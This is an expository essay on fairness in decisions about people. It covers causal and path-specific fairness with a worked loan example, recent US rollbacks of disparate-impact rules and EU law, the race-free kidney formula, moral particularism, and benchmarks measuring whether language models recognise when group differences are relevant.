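The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments could hide discrimination. Suppose a department favors applicants who live in California and also penalizes women. If most of its female applicants are Californians and most of its male applicants aren't, the two effects can cancel out, so that the department admits both sexes at the same rate.

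*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* addresses this objection. The researchers allowed for a hidden factor, such as state of residence or technical skill, that might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. They derived a condition that the records must meet if no department considered sex. For each department, the share of all female applicants who applied there and were admitted, plus the share of all male applicants who applied there and were rejected, cannot exceed 1. The same must hold with the sexes swapped. The records of Berkeley's six largest departments almost certainly meet this condition, so a process that ignored sex could have produced them, but so could one that discriminated. The researchers therefore called the question of fairness "undecidable" from this data.

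The condition is very weak, however, because neither total can exceed 1 unless more than half the applicants of one sex choose the same department. A university with six equally popular departments would meet the condition even if one of them admitted every man who applied and no women. The result shows how little we can learn from admission records once we allow for hidden causes, and it is no reason to be more suspicious of Berkeley than of other universities.

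### Forbidding some effects and permitting others

Someone who defends the Berkeley committees wants to forbid the direct effect of sex on admission but permit its effect through applicants' choice of department. Counterfactual fairness forbids both effects. Path-specific fairness requires only that an attribute not affect the decision along causal paths judged illegitimate.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a general definition. Let Π be the set of illegitimate paths, *D* the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and *W* some or all of what the decision-maker observes about a person. Write *D*(Π, *a*′) for the decision the person would receive if their race were *a*′ along the paths in Π and stayed as it is along all the others. The requirement is that

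P(*D*(Π, *a*′) = 1 | *W*) = P(*D* = 1 | *W*)

for every race *a*′. If Π contains every path and *W* is everything the decision-maker observes, this is counterfactual fairness. For the Berkeley committees, with sex in place of race, Π would contain only the direct arrow from sex to admission.

Which paths belong in Π depends on the variables along them. In 2017 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues distinguished resolving variables from proxies. Race affects both, but a resolving variable provides a legitimate explanation for different decisions, while a proxy merely stands in for race. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) applies the idea of a resolving variable to test questions. If one group gets a mathematics question wrong more often only because its members know less mathematics, their ability explains the difference and the question is fair. The question is unfair if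 members of the two groups with equal ability perform differently, perhaps because it assumes they know the rules of baseball.

*PopResume* (2026) uses a similar distinction to evaluate AI models that screen résumés. It divides résumé features into job qualifications and demographic proxies, and measures how much of a protected attribute's effect passes through each. Someone has to make that division before measuring anything. *Causal Humility* (2026) points out that one account may treat a variable as a legitimate mediator while another treats it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage.

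### A loan with two paths

We can illustrate the problem by adding a second path to the earlier lending example. Income in thousands of dollars is still 50 − 10*A* + *U*, where *A* = 1 for the group that employers discriminate against and *U* covers talent, luck and everything else. The lender now also gives each application a postcode score of 5 − 4*A*, which is lower for this group because of housing segregation. It adds this score to income and approves anyone with a total of at least 48.

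An applicant with *A* = 1 and *U* = 2 has an income of 42 and a postcode score of 1. The total is 43, so the lender refuses the loan. Changing the applicant's race along both paths gives a total of 52 + 5 = 57. Changing it along the postcode path alone gives 42 + 5 = 47, and along the income path alone gives 52 + 1 = 53.

This applicant has a complaint if the income path is illegitimate, but not if only the postcode path is, because a total of 47 is still too low.

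These verdicts concern one applicant, but the rule as a whole violates path-specific fairness on either view. For example, an applicant with *A* = 1 and *U* = 5 has a total of 46, and changing race along the postcode path alone raises it to 50, which is enough for a loan. To comply, the lender could add points to the totals of applicants with *A* = 1. The table shows how many points each view requires, and what share of this group would then get loans if *U* is spread evenly between −20 and 20. The lender approves 67.5 percent of the other group in every case.

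| Illegitimate paths | First applicant's total with race changed along them | Points to add when *A* = 1 | Approval rate when *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 (refuse) | 0 | 32.5% |
| Postcode | 47 (refuse) | 4 | 42.5% |
| Income | 53 (approve) | 10 | 57.5% |
| Both | 57 (approve) | 14 | 67.5% |

Each correction follows from a choice of paths, but nothing in the equations favors one choice over another.

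### Relevance, responsibility and redress

One common view is that a path is legitimate if it runs through something relevant to the decision. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any hiring screen should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Similarly, a lender would ask whether a factor bears on repayment, as income does because people repay loans out of it.

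Postcode is harder to classify. If people in some districts default more often than people elsewhere with the same income, a postcode score will improve the lender's predictions. But race might improve them too. If employers lay off Black workers first in a recession, Black borrowers will default more often than white borrowers who had the same income when they applied. A lender who cared only about relevance to repayment would then have a reason to refuse more Black applicants. Few people who defend relevance as the test would accept that, so they need another principle to exclude race, and it may exclude postcode as well.

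On another view, people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of circumstances they didn't choose. Philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen defended versions of this view in the 1980s. On this view, the choice of department at Berkeley is a legitimate ground only to the extent that applicants were free to choose differently. A woman whose school offered no advanced mathematics was less free to choose engineering than a man whose school offered it.

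The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people with others in the same circumstances. If two people each rank at the 55th percentile among those with a similar background, they count as having made the same effort, even if one background was much worse than the other. In the loan example, an applicant with *U* = 2 is at the 55th percentile of either group but would earn 42 in one and 52 in the other. Roemer's method would treat these incomes as equivalent and so count the income path as illegitimate. But *U* includes talent and luck, which nobody chooses either. A consistent defender of this view would therefore object to much of what determines who gets a loan, whatever the applicant's race.

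People who want to correct past injustice object to the income path more directly. The applicant lost $10,000 a year to discrimination, and a lender who relies on the lower income adds a second loss to the first. Some would even permit the direct use of race. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe an admissions committee that considers race for affirmative action but tries to prevent culturally biased tests from giving race any further influence. That committee permits the direct path and forbids an indirect one, which is the reverse of the usual judgment about Berkeley.

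It is hard to explain why a particular lender, which didn't set the applicant's wages, should provide redress. Public money could cover some of the lender's risk, as Silva suggests, but only taxpayers and legislators can decide to spend it.

### Whether the causal diagram helps

If moral judgments select the paths, it isn't obvious what a causal diagram adds. Lily Hu makes this point in her essay *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). She argues that people first judge certain outcomes to be wrongly biased, and that this judgment shapes the diagram. If a path-specific method then produces results they accept, their choice of paths seems right only because it agrees with what they already thought. If they dislike the results, they revise the choice.

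Hu also uses her example of Jamal and his possible white counterparts to argue that causal facts can't settle how large a correction should be. The gap in grades at his school and the national gap are equally real, but they would lead to corrections of different sizes.

The Berkeley case is evidence against the stronger part of Hu's argument. Someone who sees a gap of nearly ten percentage points may suspect the admissions committees of discrimination, then drop the suspicion after learning which departments men and women applied to. Their moral judgment changes because they learn how the gap arose. Hu grants that causal thinking can inform such judgments, and the example does not count against her point about the size of the correction.

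### Disparate impact in the United States

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which causal paths from race to a decision are admissible. A lender could therefore clear itself of discrimination by declaring both income and postcode legitimate. Antidiscrimination law can limit that choice.

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a policy can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how this has worked in employment cases. Workers first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose. The workers could still win by showing that a less discriminatory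 alternative existed.

Federal agencies have largely stopped supporting the doctrine. The most important change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" and stated that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule also bars lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, a practice that had been one way to provide redress.

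The rule took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the act. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for a group that represents the plaintiffs.

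Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

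An agency can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so disparate-impact doctrine survives in part. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate-impact claims (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). In January 2026, the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations and leaving interpretation of the act to the courts (HUD 2026). Because the act covers home loans, someone refused a mortgage may have a claim that someone refused a car loan lacks.

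How much protection remains depends on what counts as a justification. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. If courts applied that standard to lending, a postcode score that predicted defaults even slightly would probably pass. The office also wants plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than some external factor. A lender could then argue that employers and segregated housing had produced both gaps before anyone applied for a loan.

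### Objective justification in Europe

European Union law calls the corresponding wrong indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". As in the traditional American test, the claimant doesn't have to prove intent.

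In a 2015 Bulgarian case, an electricity company treated customers differently by district, much as a postcode score would. It placed its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, and at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this aim as legitimate but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company could achieve it in a less restrictive way. Even if it couldn't, the practice would be unlawful if the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. The Court added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin.

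The European test is therefore much stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. A lender would have to show that its postcode score was necessary to manage default risk, and a slight gain in accuracy might not justify refusing loans across a whole district. An income cutoff would be easier to defend, though a very high one could still fail.

Neither legal test corresponds exactly to path-specific fairness, because courts ask whether a criterion is justified, whereas path-specific fairness concerns the route by which race affects that criterion. A court that accepts income as a criterion usually accepts the applicant's actual income, even if an employer's discrimination affected it. The court therefore doesn't need a causal model of the applicant's life, but it gives less help to someone whose income would have been higher in a fairer society.

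### When the arrows are uncertain

The loan example came with a complete causal model, but real data does not. Income may affect where people live, and where they live may affect which jobs they can reach, and so their income. If income affects postcode, part of what looks like an effect of postcode is an effect of income. Qualifications and demographic proxies may also influence each other, so *PopResume* changes them in both possible orders and averages the results.

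Even a correct diagram may not determine how much of an effect follows each path. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen when a policy makes exceptions for business necessity. In that case, the researchers assume that people keep the same rank among comparable people when the variables that affect them change. Silva questioned a similar assumption, that each person has a single *U* whatever their race.

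*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an audit's verdict depends on the diagram. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams, too many to draw and compare. Instead, the auditor states a few restrictions, such as that criminal convictions cannot affect a person's race, and software searches for diagrams that respect them and fit repeated random samples of the data. The auditor can then see how many decisions would change under each diagram.

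The researchers first used artificial data and three standard classifiers. When they required only that the protected attribute come before the other variables, changing it overturned between 58 and 60 percent of unfavorable decisions on average. With no restrictions, the average was about 21 percent, but it ranged from zero to more than 60 percent across individual diagrams. When they ruled out a direct effect of the attribute on one of the two other variables, the average fell below 1 percent.

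They describe this last result as confident evidence that there was no discrimination. But the confidence comes from agreement among the diagrams that the restriction allows, and the restriction may be wrong. An auditor who mistakenly rules out an arrow could clear a discriminatory system and report a narrow margin of error.

A modest and plausible restriction on the causal diagram is sometimes enough. Valério and colleagues trained classifiers on court records from Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would reoffend, without using race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history and don't affect one another. Under these assumptions, changing Black defendants' race to white reversed between 28 and 39 percent of the predictions that they would reoffend, depending on the classifier. Uncertainty about the diagram changed these figures by only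 a few percentage points. However, the method assumes no hidden common causes, so it can't answer an objection like Kruskal's.

Better data may reduce uncertainty about the arrows in the causal graph, and sometimes about hidden causes, but it won't resolve a disagreement about whether a path is legitimate. *Causal Humility* treats that disagreement as a separate matter.

### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

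Nilforoshan and colleagues found a problem that remains even when everyone agrees on the diagram and the paths. They consider a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. To a given stakeholder, the value of admitting an applicant is

*u* = *r* + λ*m*,

where *r* is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, and *m* is 1 for members of an underrepresented group and 0 for everyone else. The number λ measures how much the stakeholder values diversity, and it can be zero or any positive number.

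They prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This means the college could adopt another policy that all these stakeholders would prefer, however much or little they care about diversity. The theorem also covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness.

A policy that is not dominated must admit the applicants in each group whose chance of graduating is above some cutoff for that group. Otherwise, the college could replace an admitted applicant with one from the same group who is more likely to graduate, and so produce more graduates without changing its diversity. Path-specific fairness imposes further equations on the policy. The college has only one cutoff per group to adjust, so a set of cutoffs will satisfy all the equations only by coincidence.

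The theorem has several assumptions:

- Stakeholders agree about which applicants are worth admitting if there is room, and about how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.
- The value of applicants varies continuously, with no large cluster of applicants who have exactly the same value.
- The information *W* sorts applicants into a finite number of categories, and at least two of these can include members of every group.
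- "Almost every" has a technical meaning. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare among possible populations as a single point is on a line.

In a simulation of college admissions with 100,000 applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both test scores and preparation for college. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. Forbidding only the effect of race that passed directly from opportunities to test scores led to the same lottery. Other policies would have admitted more students from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates.

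Fairness requires the college to admit by lottery. The applicant with the highest chance of admission might have had any test score if her race had been different, so her chance must equal a weighted average, across all scores, of the chances of people in the other group. None of those chances is higher than hers, so the average can equal hers only if everyone in that group has the same chance as she does. Each remaining applicant's chance must also equal an average of that group's chances, so all applicants have the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

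The argument fails if race changes every score by the same amount. A college could then comply by setting cutoffs that differ by that amount. Adding 14 points works in the loan example for this reason. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, since race probably affects people's scores by different amounts.

A defender of causal fairness can dispute what the stakeholders care about. The theorem covers people who judge a policy only by who gets in and who graduates, which excludes anyone who thinks it wrong to hold the effects of segregation against an applicant even when doing so produces better results. The chance of graduating, *r*, may also be biased. If professors give Black students less help, *r* will be lower for those students, and a college that selects on it will pass on the professors' unfairness.

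The preferred alternative may also be illegal. The underrepresented group has lower scores on average in the simulation, so a single cutoff would admit fewer of its members than the lottery does. The college can do better than the lottery on both diversity and graduation only by treating applicants differently by race, which the Supreme Court largely prohibited in 2023.

The theorem also proves only that a better policy exists, and that policy might be only slightly better. "Almost every" refers to all mathematically possible populations, and a real population might be close enough to an exception for the loss to be small. Anyone who argues that the loss is small needs evidence about the population in question, since the simulated lottery shows that the loss can be severe.

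Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that the college include preferences for diversity directly in what it tries to maximize, then choose the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that this requires estimating the effects of each decision and finding out what people want. Their theorem is a serious objection to adopting causal fairness to help disadvantaged groups, because those groups may do worse under it. The theorem is a weaker objection to a borrower's complaint that the lender penalized her for living where segregation had left her family, because she could make that complaint even if the lender's policy had the best results overall.

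## Cases where different people should get different answers

The disputes over lending and admissions concern facts that are correlated with race or sex, such as income or choice of department. Sometimes the attribute itself is a good reason to answer differently, so a system that gives everyone the same answer makes a mistake.

Suppose a clothing store forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. It can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but American employment law generally requires it to let a Muslim applicant wear a hijab, unless this would cause the business undue hardship. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar case involving a headscarf and the retailer Abercrombie & Fitch. The majority wrote that the law "does not demand mere neutrality" toward religious practices, so an employer can break the law by applying the same rule to everyone.

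A 55-year-old woman who asks a chatbot which cancer screenings she needs should hear about mammograms and cervical tests, while a man of the same age should hear about prostate cancer screening. An invariance test that changed only the user's sex would count these correct answers as a violation. A request for notable women filmmakers should also get different names than a request for notable men. *BioPro* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models that work with images. Assuming that a nurse is a woman is a stereotype, but a medical description may rightly depend on the patient's sex.

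### Measuring difference awareness

Difference awareness is a model's ability to treat groups differently when a relevant difference justifies it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. One of these, Tamkin and colleagues' set of hypothetical decisions, counts any effect of a person's age or sex as bias, even when the decision is whether to go on a date. Only three of the 37 both made clear what the right answer was and required a model to tell groups apart.

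Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four cover facts and four cover values. In each, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. The example of the store with the headwear rule comes from the legal benchmark. A researcher with legal training drew 66 situations for that benchmark from case law, and the team reworded each one about 15 times.

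Every question offers a choice between one group, the other group and no difference. Among the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, let *A* be the number for which the model picks the right group, *B* the number for which it picks the wrong group, and *C* the number for which it answers "no difference". Among the other 1,000, let *D* and *E* be the numbers for which it picks the first or the second group, although neither is right. The two scores are

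difference awareness = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*) and contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*).

Difference awareness is the share of relevant differences that the model identifies. Contextual awareness falls when the model also reports differences where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores about one third on both. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picked a group, and picked correctly whenever there was a relevant difference, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, on contextual awareness.

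Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest on two popular older tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The researchers also gave three of the larger models four instructions that earlier work had proposed for reducing bias, such as telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. These instructions nearly always lowered difference awareness, especially on questions about values. They also changed factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, once told to be fair, that neither sex was. The one exception was the benchmark on asylum claims, where the instructions may have made models less willing to deny asylum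 to both groups. Instructions that encouraged attention to group differences raised difference awareness on the value questions but generally lowered contextual awareness, which is how well a model judges when to distinguish between groups.

### Results from newer models

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 250 questions from each of the eight benchmarks. Each question was presented in 22 formats, which differed in details such as how the options were marked and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows the lowest and highest difference awareness across formats. The first four benchmarks concern facts and the last four concern values.

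| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religions in different countries | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Groups overrepresented in occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Legally permitted differences | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Asylum claims | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Offensive phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
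| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

Both models now do fairly well on the legal questions. They score below chance on religion, but those questions ask which of two countries has the larger share of Christians, for example, so the models may not remember the statistics. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 had a contextual awareness of at least 0.96 but low difference awareness, meaning that it hardly ever singled out a group when it shouldn't have but missed most of the cases where it should have.

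Although the formats had nothing to do with fairness, they explained about 90 percent of the variation in difference awareness across repeated runs for a typical model and benchmark. Gemma 2 9B's scores on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. This variation is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, including those in the original study.

Some researchers think that models can recognize group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) by putting the value questions to ten models. Asking a second time, usually with an instruction to avoid bias, lowered difference awareness in 33 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on affirmative action fell from 77 to 25 percent. The researchers then had the models decide whether group membership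 mattered before they answered each question, and Luna's score rose to 90 percent. But Luna judged that group membership mattered in 97 percent of the questions, when it mattered in only half, and its accuracy over all the questions fell from 60 to 52 percent.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Luna's difference awareness on offensive phrases was 44 percent when they replaced its first decision with the correct one, and 43 percent when they replaced it with the opposite one. If the extra step helped by supplying a judgment about relevance, a wrong judgment should have lowered the score more. The models also had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

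Small models can also treat group differences as relevant when they are not. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B only whether answering a question correctly required recognizing group differences. The model answered yes for 88.6 percent of 1,624 questions, although only 50.2 percent required it. So models that too often answer "no difference" when choosing between groups may also too often answer that groups matter when asked directly.

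### Same, different or either

To make a chatbot invariant only where it should be, a developer first has to separate the cases where it should be from those where it shouldn't. Demir and colleagues did this for 2,582 prompt pairs; 1,636 changed the race mentioned and 946 changed the gender.

| The two replies | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Should be the same | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
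| Should differ | 379 | Notable women or men filmmakers |
| May do either | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

The language model Kimi K2.5 built the pairs from four public collections of prompts and facts, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled them using a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. Under this policy, replies should differ if one version of the prompt is factually impossible, if the answer must list different people, if the attribute changes an assessment of health or risk, or if the user wants a resource that differs between groups. The labeler must then name the content that should differ. Unclear cases go in the "either" group.

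Demir and colleagues plan to release the prompt pairs but not the data splits or the rubrics for grading replies, because they don't want to present their judgments about which requests should be invariant as "ground truth". This modesty is understandable, but the labels determine what a model trained on them learns to ignore, and outsiders can't dispute them without seeing them.

### The case for ignoring groups

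Treating groups the same is usually right. In two-thirds of the pairs, both prompts should get the same reply, and even among the 1,144 pairs from a collection of health questions, only 87 need different replies. These figures may understate how often group membership matters in practice, because the researchers added a race or gender to many prompts that hadn't mentioned one, whereas people who bring up their own sex or race often have a reason.

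Models that adapt to a group may stereotype its members. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that models given a demographic profile of the user produced stereotyped replies rather than personal ones, and that real conversation history partly corrected this. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests models that listen to speech, counts adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly asks for it. That rule prevents many unwelcome guesses, but it fails a user who doesn't know that her sex is relevant, such as a woman with chest pain who doesn't think to ask whether heart attacks feel different in women.

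Teaching a model to recognize when differences between people matter can also make its explanations worse. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a Catholic diocese is hiring a director of religious education and may legitimately prefer Catholics. Before training, the model wrongly said that the diocese should ignore religion. After training, it gave the right answer but justified it by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6 percent, so the problem is largely avoidable.

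People can also reasonably disagree with some of the answers that Wang and colleagues count as correct. In their affirmative action benchmark, if Black Americans are underrepresented in a well-paid occupation, the correct answer is to make a greater effort to increase their representation. An opponent of affirmative action would choose "no additional effort" and regard a model's low score as a point in its favor. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise people to use only the benchmarks whose values suit their purpose and generally not to average across them. But a model that gets the hijab question wrong is mistaken about the law, whatever anyone's values are.

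### Race in the kidney formula

Even experts can change their minds about whether a group difference is relevant. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. For more than two decades, the recommended American formulas adjusted the result for race. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* that data had suggested American adults with African ancestry had consistently higher creatinine levels.

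The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, so an estimate of 55 became about 64. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease from this test when the estimate is below 60. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes the risk that the adjustment could overestimate kidney function in some Black patients and so delay their diagnosis and referral for a transplant. Clinics also had no standard way to classify patients by race, and it was unclear whether to apply the adjustment to multiracial patients.

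In 2020 two American kidney organizations set up a task force. It considered 26 approaches to estimating kidney function, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, and in 2021 recommended a new formula that leaves out race. By late October 2022, 70 percent of recent laboratory reports in a large American database used the new formula.

The new formula still uses age and sex. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that race is treated differently because it is a social and political construct rather than a biological one. Creatinine levels still differ on average between people with and without African ancestry, but experts changed their view of whether race should enter the calculation. Someone who labeled prompt pairs about this test "should differ" in 2015 would have been following medical guidance, but the same label would have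 been out of date by 2022.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that replacing the 2009 formula with the 2021 formula made estimates of kidney function misleading. An estimate of 75 used to correspond to essentially the same measured kidney function in Black patients as in others, but under the 2021 formula it corresponds to very different kidney function in the two groups.

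Each formula therefore satisfies a different invariance requirement. The 2021 formula gives the same estimate to any two patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level, whatever their race. With the 2009 formula, a given estimate indicates the same kidney function whatever the patient's race. As long as creatinine levels differ between groups with equally healthy kidneys, a formula based on creatinine generally can't satisfy both requirements. The lender faced a similar choice between ignoring race and correcting for it.

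The choice of formula may have only a modest practical effect in some populations. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the formulas in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The 2021 formula gave lower estimates of kidney function for people of African ancestry, and somewhat more of them were classified as having kidney disease, but estimates of cardiovascular risk hardly changed.

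A better measurement could remove the conflict. Estimates of kidney function based on cystatin C, a protein in the blood, do not appear to depend on race or ancestry, but the test is relatively expensive and not widely available. Group membership often matters only because it stands in for something nobody has measured. Even the need for cervical screening depends on whether the patient has a cervix, which their stated sex usually, but not always, indicates.

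### Dancy's argument

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued that cases like these are typical of morality. He defends moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His main premise is that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one context can count against it in another, or not count at all. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it stops being one if you learn that they stole it from the library. The pleasure an act would give someone normally counts in its favor, but a torturer's pleasure in his work makes the torture worse.

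If Dancy is right, no finite list of irrelevant features holds everywhere. A user's sex is irrelevant to a recipe but relevant to cancer screening. An applicant's religion doesn't affect whether she can run a cash register, but it does affect whether the store may forbid her headscarf. Adding more features to the list doesn't help, because the ones already on it sometimes matter. Whoever writes the list could add exceptions, but a new context might always require another one.

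Generalists, the philosophers who believe in moral principles, have several replies. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the context, as in "Pleasure counts in favor of an act, unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering." Roger Crisp argues that features whose significance changes with context were never the basic reasons. In the book example, the basic reason is who is entitled to the book, and that matters in the same way in both versions. Similarly, a generalist could say that a patient's sex matters only because it affects the risk of disease, and that people with the same risks and needs should always get the same advice. This requirement may well hold everywhere, but, as Westen would point out, nobody can apply it without knowing which facts determine a person's risks and needs.

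Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked in 2000 how people could learn to judge new cases from a limited number of examples if no pattern connected the cases. This is a good objection to the idea that morality has no patterns, but a weaker defense of written lists, because people can learn patterns they can't state. Most people can recognize a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

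The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Dancy allows that some features count in a certain way by default, unless the context changes that. Similarly, the labeling policy of Demir and colleagues presumes sameness for many requests and lists grounds for departing from it. A particularist could use such a policy as a guide but would not expect anyone to complete the list. Someone might come close for software that only makes loan decisions, but Dancy's argument is much stronger for a general chatbot, which receives requests its developers never imagined.

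### Requiring a matched change

Instead of forbidding any change in the output, a specification can require the output to change in a way that matches the change in the input. Let *g* be a change to the input, such as replacing "woman" with "man", and let *h* be a change to the output. Then the requirement is that

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *h*(*f*(*x*)).

Mathematicians call this property equivariance. Invariance is the special case in which *h* leaves the output unchanged. May's condition about swapping the two options on every ballot is another example of equivariance.

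Demir and colleagues use a matched change for replies that mention the person concerned. Their rules turn "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" into the same advice about a male patient, but leave phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged. The rules do not change names, so applying them to a list of women filmmakers would produce a list of the same women with male pronouns.

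No simple rule could turn a good list of women filmmakers into a good list of men filmmakers, because there are many good lists of each and no natural way to pair them. For cancer screening, a doctor could specify how the answer should change with the patient's sex by replacing the tests that only women need with the ones that only men need. But the doctor would first have to know both correct answers, which an invariance test does not require.

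A weaker requirement is that the two replies differ in some way. It would catch a chatbot that gave the same list of filmmakers in both cases, but a chatbot that listed real men and invented the women would pass.

Demir and colleagues conclude that there is "no single formal target" for replies that should differ, so they require invariance only for the pairs labeled "same". Where replies should differ, judge models grade each one separately. A judge can give more than a middling score for using the attribute only if it names a specific claim or recommendation, not just a change of pronouns, that makes the reply better than one that ignored the attribute. A reply whose tone follows a stereotype, such as extra reassurance for women, gets at most 1 out of 4 for tone.

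Sometimes we can require one part of a reply to stay the same and let another part change. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a method that first answers the question without using the user's identity. It then adapts only the presentation, for example for a high school student or someone with a PhD, and checks that the content has not changed. The replies became easier or harder to read as intended, and their quality depended little on who was asking. On two sets of questions, answer quality depended more on the user's identity when the researchers simply told a model to adapt its style. The method suits questions whose answers are the same for everyone, so it would not help with cancer screening, where the two users need different facts.

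## Harms that lie in relations between people

A chatbot that gives a woman and a man the same advice on cancer screening gets the facts wrong for one of them. Identical treatment can also wrong people even when it involves no factual error. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971 by five votes to four, partly because it affected both races alike. Many people would still say that the city wronged its Black residents in a way it did not wrong its white ones.

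If so, the city did them a relational harm, a wrong that lies in how people or groups stand in relation to one another and not only in what one person receives. Philosophers dispute what makes discrimination wrong, and whether an invariance requirement can rule out relational harms depends partly on the answer.

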